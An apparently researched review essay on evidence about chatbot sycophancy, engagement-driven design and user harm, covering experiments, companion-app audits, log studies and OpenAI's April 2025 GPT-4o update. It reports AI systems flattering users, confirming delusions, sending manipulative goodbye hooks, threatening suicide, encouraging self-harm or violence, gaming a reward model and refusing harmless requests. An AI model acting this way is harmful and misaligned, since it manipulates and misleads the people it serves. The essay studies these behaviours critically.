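| Baseline chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The baseline chatbot therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, while the more sycophantic version left it almost unchanged. With the baseline chatbot, the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only 10 of those effects were even marginally significant on their own. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee.

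Part of the 0.22 may come from three tasks with only two possible answers. Someone leaning towards "yes" in such a task can change only to "no", so anything that makes choices more random will make the two groups' answers more similar. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about their answers in these tasks instead of the answers, the overall estimate fell to 0.13.

They also described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to polarize choices, and only six people predicted both that it would make choices less polarized and that sycophancy would weaken this effect. Anyone who reads a bad flattery score as a warning is likewise inferring a chatbot's effect on users from its behaviour.

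Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to the chatbot telling people things they hadn't considered, even while agreeing with them. When one participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs, the chatbot replied that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer.

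It is harder to say whether decisions improved on tasks without a correct answer. The researchers count people's greater certainty as a good sign, but their own results suggest that flattery can make people feel better informed than they are. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline did but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors wasn't significant in every analysis.

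The set-up may also have encouraged more careful conversations than people have at home. Participants could earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, and they had to chat for at least two and a half minutes, whereas people at home can stop as soon as the chatbot agrees with them.

### How both results can hold

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann agree on the effect of adding sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared a chatbot with no chatbot, but when they compared their two chatbots with each other, they also found that the more sycophantic one left people closer to their first inclination, by about 0.18 standard deviations.

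An invented example shows how the other results fit. Suppose people who think they were right in a quarrel would rate their confidence at 5.0 out of 7 if they talked to nobody. Suppose also that any chatbot lowers this rating by 0.6 by raising points they had overlooked, and that its stance then moves the rating up or down.

| | Effect of overlooked points | Effect of the chatbot's stance | Final rating |
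|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | | | 5.0 |
| Disapproving chatbot | −0.6 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| Typical chatbot | −0.6 | +0.4 | 4.8 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.6 | +0.6 | 5.0 |

The typical chatbot makes people a full point surer of themselves than the disapproving one does, which is about what Cheng and colleagues found in the live chats. Compared with no chat, it makes people slightly less sure, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results would suggest. The more sycophantic chatbot leaves people as sure as they would have been without a chat.

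The relevant comparison depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. The comparison with no chat applies if they would have brooded alone, while the comparison with a disapproving adviser fits better if they would have called a frank friend, because human advisers approved of users' actions much less often than the models did.

The example shows that the results are compatible, but the topic of conversation could still matter. In the $3 task, the researchers wrote an opening message that outlined the rules for the chatbot. When someone asks about a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account and can't bring up what the user left out. Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the effect of overlooked points in the example were −0.2 instead of −0.6, the typical chatbot would leave people at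 5.2, surer of themselves than if they had talked to nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as sharing money with a stranger or pricing a carbon offset, and people never had to judge their own past behaviour. They accept that flattery may have stronger effects where someone's identity or pride is involved. They cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect on attitudes but deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable models sometimes did.

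Cheng and colleagues mostly measured intentions, and someone who feels disinclined to apologize may still do so a few days later. Conlon and Schwardmann measured actual choices, but most involved only a few dollars. A better test would have people discuss their own quarrels with a typical chatbot, with a blunter one, or not at all, then ask both parties a week later whether either had apologized.

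### Does a sycophancy score predict the effect?

Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to testing whether a score like those from lab benchmarks predicts what happens to users. Their participants started from a default opening message, which they could edit before sending. There were 60 defaults, one for each combination of task and leaning. To get this score, the researchers sent the default messages to the chatbots and had an LLM judge work out what share of the arguments in the first reply supported the user's leaning.

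They then compared the scores with the measured effects on participants for each task and both versions of the chatbot. The chatbot did less to bring choices together when its first reply was more one-sided. A share of supporting arguments 10 percentage points higher went with about 0.07 standard deviations less depolarization (p = 0.004). This share was a better predictor than ratings of how much the chatbot agreed with the user, and ratings of how flattering it was were the worst predictor.

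A score like this can rank the effects correctly without showing whether they are harmful. In full conversations, 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, so it counts as sycophantic, yet it drew people away from that leaning. The more sycophantic version had a share of 77% and an effect close to zero. A straight line through those two averages reaches zero at about 80%, and above that a chatbot would start to polarize choices. Two points are a weak basis for a cut-off, but without data on people, a developer might have put it at 50%, where the arguments are balanced.

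The researchers also sent the 60 openings to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65% scored less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none scored as high as the more sycophantic version. Scores had not risen significantly since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that models on the market probably don't polarize choices of this kind either.

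That conclusion assumes that two chatbots with the same score affect people in the same way. Kirk and colleagues relied on the same assumption when they converted test scores into doses of friendliness. No participants talked to the 54 models. The link between score and effect comes from differences between tasks and between two sets of instructions, so it may not hold for differences between models. In about a quarter of cases, the judge found no arguments on either side, and the researchers entered these as 50%, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

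Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on published benchmarks. Three had system prompts: "objective" put accuracy ahead of agreement, while "soft" and "hard" called for mild and strong sycophancy. The baseline version had none of these prompts. They then randomly assigned people to the same four versions in two studies. In one, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

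| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks** | | | | |
| Correct answers after repeated pushback (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Quarrels in which it cleared both parties (*ELEPHANT*'s moral test) | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| **Participants** | | | | |
| Discussions that changed the user's opinion | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions that moved the user away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
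| Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% in the baseline version to 8.7% in the hard version, but users changed their opinions about as often with every version, and the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly. The differences that did appear were mostly between the objective version and the others. Users of the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than users of the baseline, and fewer of them moved towards a more extreme opinion. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that less sycophantic chatbots moderate choices more.

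With about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed moderate effects. The benchmark may also have tested a behavior that rarely came up in their study. It uses TruthfulQA questions, which have correct answers, and a simulated user who keeps pushing for a wrong one. The participants discussed matters of opinion, for about three and a half exchanges on average, and a chatbot that gives up correct answers under pressure may do little harm to people who don't press it.

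### Do people want more flattery?

If users prefer flattering chatbots, developers have a commercial reason to make them. Cheng and colleagues warn of this because their participants trusted the approving chatbot more and were more likely to say they would return to it. But the only alternative they tested was a chatbot that disapproved of what people had done.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees"), describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular default model without special instructions. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful messages. The default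 model had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement with the problem.

Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of them. The study's prompts changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

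Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred less flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference. For a random 1% of participants, their answer about wanting the same chatbot could determine which one they got later, so people had some reason to answer honestly. The choice of model affected this answer more than flattery did. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

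These results are consistent with approval rising with flattery up to about the level of current chatbots, then levelling off or dipping. Yu and Rau similarly found that people's reported trust in replies rose and then fell as the amount of validation increased. If this pattern is right, developers gain little by adding flattery but could lose approval by removing it, which would give them a reason to keep the current default.

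Averages also obscure differences among users. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance, but nearly half chose one of the others. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

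Some people who want a frank opinion may not notice that they aren't getting one. According to Stanford's (2026) account of the work by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective at the same rate. In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, an experiment registered for May 2026, participants answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's responses to most of them. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers, which could show whether people still rate an agreeable reply highly once they know it is wrong.

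All this evidence about what people want comes from first impressions, and their tastes may change with use. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, people found the friendlier chatbots more engaging at first, but most of that difference faded over time. Thumbs-up ratings from real users have a similar limitation, because a user who approves of a reply may not come back.

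## Do messages that discourage leaving keep people talking?

People's ratings of a chatbot can mislead, but researchers can also observe whether people keep talking. This is easier on companion apps, which offer invented characters to befriend or date, because some users say goodbye before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early online chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. The share was over half in the longest conversations.

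A goodbye is the obvious moment for a retention hook, and DarkBench's user-retention prompts don't cover it.

### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Two of the researchers marked which replies were emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

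PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps is 31%. The abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real", although they came from a script.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then picked one of three goodbyes to send. Jessie answered at random with either a kind farewell or a manipulative reply taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or carry on for up to ten minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but the researchers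 didn't tell them beforehand.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind farewell | | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 16% | 98 | 3.60 |
| "Grabbing" the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 |
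| Pleading that it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.93 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

All five tactics kept people longer than the kind farewell did. The 14-fold increase the paper claims is in the number of messages, from a baseline of about one for every four people. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds to the conversation. It worked equally well in a second experiment, with 1,160 people, whether they had chatted for 5 or 15 minutes.

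### Curiosity, anger or good manners?

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger was associated with more messages and more words under all five tactics, but not with more time, which suggests that people told Jessie off and then left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the effect. In the second experiment, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57.

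The evidence that curiosity explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. People were randomly assigned a reply, not a level of curiosity, and they reported how curious they felt only after they had finished chatting. In the second experiment, the rise in curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds, which is small compared with the 82-second effect in the first.

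Politeness may explain some of the rest. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these people answered politely, and 75% said again that they wanted to leave. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening. The questionnaires had no questions about politeness, so the researchers couldn't compare its effect with that of curiosity.

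### Do people notice, and do they mind?

A company that uses these tactics may lose users later. To estimate that risk, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the arm-grabbing, 70 after the pleading and 60 after the demand for an answer. The arm-grabbing and the pleading also made people more willing to say the company deserved to be sued.

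The chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply, even though people rated it as more manipulative. So the tactic that kept people talking longest did not seem to harm the company. But the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", and the hint might have compared badly with the kind farewell used earlier. The scores also reflect people's intentions toward an app that none of them had used.

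People may not notice subtler tactics, and so may not object to them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 pairs of chatbot replies. Only one reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern. The interviewer didn't tell participants this, but did ask whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

Of 34 participants, 31 noticed when a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep. Only 19 noticed "interaction padding", the use of long-winded answers or needless questions to prolong an exchange, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Some took the padding for thoroughness and the compliments for politeness. Users at home, with no interviewer asking about manipulation, would probably notice less.

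Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) where they recognized the manipulation. For flattery, they did so in 8 of 25 cases. Only 17 people had noticed the flattery, so the 25 may include people who recognized it only after the interviewer explained it. One participant said that flattery was manipulation, "just not in a bad way". None of the scenarios involved a goodbye, so the study can't show how people would judge the hooks in the audit.

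### From the audit to real users

Few studies connect a test of chatbots to a test on people as closely as De Freitas and colleagues do. Their experiment used replies from the audited apps and measured what people did rather than what they said they would do, so its results can support a rough forecast. If each tactic is weighted by how often it appeared in the audit, a manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds on average. On PolyBuzz, where 59% of goodbyes drew such a reply, that comes to about 24 seconds per goodbye. If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, these replies would lengthen the average PolyBuzz conversation by three to five seconds.

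The forecast could be badly wrong in either direction. GPT-4o had no history with the characters it talked to, and those characters may respond differently to someone who has confided in them for a year. The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. Some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job, while others may have been in a hurry to start their next paid task. The experiment lasted only minutes, so it can't show whether someone who stays an extra minute will come back the next day or be lonelier in six months.

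Some real users do receive messages that discourage leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and most of them shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study can't show how common such messages are.

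### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Companies can measure retention directly by giving different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, a method called A/B testing. Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, did this well before the audit. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes Chai's system, in which the chatbot wrote four possible replies to each user message. A smaller program, called a reward model, scored the replies, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

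The company trained the reward model on past conversations, judging each reply by what the user did next. One version predicted whether the user would write back. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both. The company tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

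| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would bring the number to about 13.

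The version that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.5. Three versions are too few for this to mean much, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a long conversation as a sign that the user will return. Length also depends on factors other than the chatbot's wording. When the company added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

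Training a model to get people to write back could produce retention hooks without anyone intending it. "Goodnight, sleep well" often ends a conversation, so the reward model learns to score it low. "Before you go, one more thing" counts as a good reply whenever the user asks what the thing is. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether training produced such hooks in their chatbot, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the hooks in their audit came from. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used them, though by 2025 it may have been running very different models.

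More recent evidence comes from Meta, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports week-long A/B tests of eight successive models, released between mid-2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in "breadth" (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and 19.4% in "depth" (how much they used them if they used them at all).

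The depth figure leaves out people who didn't use the characters, so it can rise without anyone talking more. Suppose 50 light users send 10 messages each and 50 heavy users send 50 each, an average of 30. If a new model drives away half of the light users, the average among those who remain rises to about 37. Breadth would fall in that case, but in Meta's successful tests it rose too.

Some of the gains probably came from a better product. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. In tests on real users' prompts, the model refused more than 20% of harmless requests at the start of the project and less than 5% by the end. Nie and colleagues list emojis and preachiness among their quality measures but not retention hooks, so it isn't clear whether hooks also became more common. The A/B tests measured use but not whether people benefited from it.

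Meta's one failure also shows that an automatic score can mislead. On prompts from users, its reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually wide margin. But depth fell by 2.9% when users got the new version. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they now treat very high scores as a warning.

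### Is longer use a harm?

Developers often treat the time people spend with a chatbot as a sign of its quality. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk for longer to a chatbot they find captivating, and *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) uses the average time per visiting user to measure how engaging a chatbot is. This is reasonable for much everyday use. Someone who spends an hour on an adventure story with an invented character may be enjoying it as they would a novel.

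Daily use of an AI companion need not be especially habit-forming either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

But time with a chatbot can replace time with people, as the French trial and the two-week deactivation experiment suggest. Conversations may also run long for troubling reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message of romantic interest from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient were also associated with longer conversations. These messages may not have caused the extra length,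 since people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. But a reward model trained on conversation length would score them higher either way.

Longer use is therefore neither harmful nor beneficial in itself. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, the engaging voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot but had no detectable effect on their well-being. A muddled answer can also prolong a conversation, because the user has to ask again. A benchmark that penalizes everything that lengthens conversations would penalize good stories as well as pleas to stay.

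Hooks sent when a user says goodbye are easier to judge, because the user has just said what they want. Most of the people who wrote back to Jessie repeated that they wanted to go, and the hint kept people talking without making further conversation seem more enjoyable. That is a good reason to object to these messages even if they take up less than a minute of each user's time. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that designers let conversations end naturally and keep chatbots from acting needy or distressed when users leave. A companion app could test whether the hooks also do lasting harm by switching them off for a random half of its users and, some months later, asking everyone how they were sleeping, how often they saw friends and whether they wished they used the app less.

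## What do real conversation logs show, and do user ratings reveal it?

Software can measure how long people talk to a chatbot without reading the conversations, but finding out how often the chatbot flatters them or makes decisions for them requires reading what was said. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public site for its Claude models.

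### Reading chats without human readers

The researchers used Clio, a tool that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. As Anthropic (2026) describes it, a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The researcher sees only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

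For this study, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and Claude had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's messages.

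This protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can open the conversations to check. Sharma and colleagues did compare Opus's ratings with human ones on a test set, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate".

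Small error rates also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, while the study's highest rate of severe distortion is 0.076%. Other mistakes lower the measured rate, because Haiku's first pass discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

### Three kinds of "disempowerment potential"

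Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers rated whether each conversation was the kind that could lead to disempowerment. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
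|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusional belief or makes up information | About 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All three severe rates are below one in 1,000. The three kinds rank in the opposite order in the last two columns, so which problem looks most common depends on the cut-off.

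In some severe cases, users thought that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude told them their evidence was "CONFIRMED" or a "SMOKING GUN". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote users' romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending.

Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation, and rarely from outright invention. But someone who asks Claude to write a breakup text and sends it unchanged may have received neither praise nor agreement. A model with a perfect score on a sycophancy benchmark could still write that text, so Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient.

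About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the conversations are personal.

### How much of the potential becomes harm?

Sharma and colleagues compare potential to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness, so the doctor could override the patient's wishes. Most of the time, this power leads to no harm.

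The researchers also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, meaning signs within a conversation that the user had adopted a false belief (reality distortion) or had acted in a way they regretted (action distortion). They found the first in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations out of 1.5 million. They detected no actualized distortion of value judgments. In the action cases, users had often sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

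The researchers point out that these rates probably understate how often people come to hold false beliefs or regret what they did. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot, or may do so in a different conversation, and Clio examined each conversation separately.

The rates could still overstate what Claude caused. Many users arrived with a suspicion and looked for support, and a man who already believes his neighbour is spying on him might confront the neighbour even without a chatbot's encouragement. The logs contain no comparison group of equally suspicious people who talked to nobody. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a chatbot that mostly supported people's leanings still drew them away from those leanings, which suggests that a chatbot's effect can't be reliably inferred from a transcript.

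About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Both potential and actualized disempowerment were more common among people in distress, who may well be easier to sway. But Opus rated vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text, so it may have rated harrowing conversations as worse on both.

### Why did the rate rise in 2025?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

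A shift towards personal topics explains some of the rise, but rates also rose within those topics. The timing roughly fits the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, the rise took months, and a new model's behaviour should change the numbers at once. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Alternatively, different people may have been leaving ratings. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 4%, have disempowerment potential. If a better model eliminates 200 complaints about broken code, those 40 make up 5% of the remaining 800, although no personal conversation has changed. Software's share of the rated conversations did fall, but the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

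Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next, even as disempowerment potential rose in its logs. Both can be true because the logs also depend on who the users are and what they ask for. A falling sycophancy score is therefore poor evidence that personal conversations are getting safer.

### Do users give these conversations a thumbs-down?

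Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three kinds. A company therefore can't rely on bad ratings to find these conversations.

Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments against their own values, often with regret. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false. That makes sense, since people who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it.

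Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for the useful answers that came before a flattering one. We also can't tell how the same user would have rated a different reply. A person who likes long personal conversations with Claude might approve of a frank answer just as readily.

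Timing could account for part of the gap. Sharma and colleagues found the pattern across all topics, but they compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while flagged conversations also became more common. Suppose flagged conversations got the average rating for their month but were twice as common in the second of those months. Across both months, 81.0% of them would get a thumbs-up, compared with 79.7% of all conversations, a gap of 1.3 percentage points even if users had no preference for disempowerment. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

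The same researchers also ran a test without real users. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then scored the replies with a preference model, a program used in training that predicts which replies people would favour. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering.

One example shows how debatable the "disempowerment potential" label can be. A tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies advise eating first. The one graded as disempowering gives orders, while the other leaves the decision to the user, and the preference model strongly favoured the orders. Many people in that situation would also prefer to be told what to do, so some of the conversations that users liked despite their "disempowerment potential" may simply have been helpful.

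In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a similar choice between two replies to a personal question. One reply supplied an answer, while the other came from a model retrained to leave more of the thinking to the user. People preferred the ready-made answer overall, which is the only preference a thumbs button records, but they chose the other reply when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.

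### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had lab test results and user approval when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By the following Monday, it was withdrawing the update. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

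The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score a model's replies during training, and the model learns to write replies that score higher. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What OpenAI saw | What the check missed |
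|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Results generally looked good | No test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage didn't separate being helpful from being agreeable |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Testers worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

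OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A few testers were uneasy about the new version, but OpenAI released it because its numbers were good. The company then spent two days watching early usage and feedback, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

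The episode is weak evidence against sycophancy benchmarks, because OpenAI wasn't using one to decide on releases. It does show that general quality scores and user approval can't replace one. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process and will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's A/B test could also have shown how flattery affects people, because it gave real users either a more sycophantic model or the existing one. But it measured what users liked and how they used the product, not whether they made worse decisions or quarrelled more. Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic replies in production traffic, so it is unclear how much the model's behaviour changed.

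A longer test might have changed the result on user approval, since the extra appeal of friendlier chatbots mostly faded over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but not with false beliefs, because Claude's users kept rating those conversations highly.

### Chats from people with delusional beliefs

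Outside researchers can get logs directly from users, so they don't depend on a company to choose the questions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Jared Moore, who led the work, told Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that the team had earlier used simulations and that real users' data was the natural next step.

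A language model labelled the messages using 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. It labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but the definition is broad and includes restating what the user has said to show understanding, as a good listener does. More worryingly, it labelled 37.5% as giving the user or their ideas grand significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was far more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages.

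Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Another 82 messages contained violent thoughts about other people. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in these cases, a third in one place and 17% in another.

The study can't show how common such conversations are or whether flattery caused the delusions, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm and excluded logs without evidence of delusions. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o, but that may only reflect how many people used it, since the study had no logs from GPT-4o users who stayed well.

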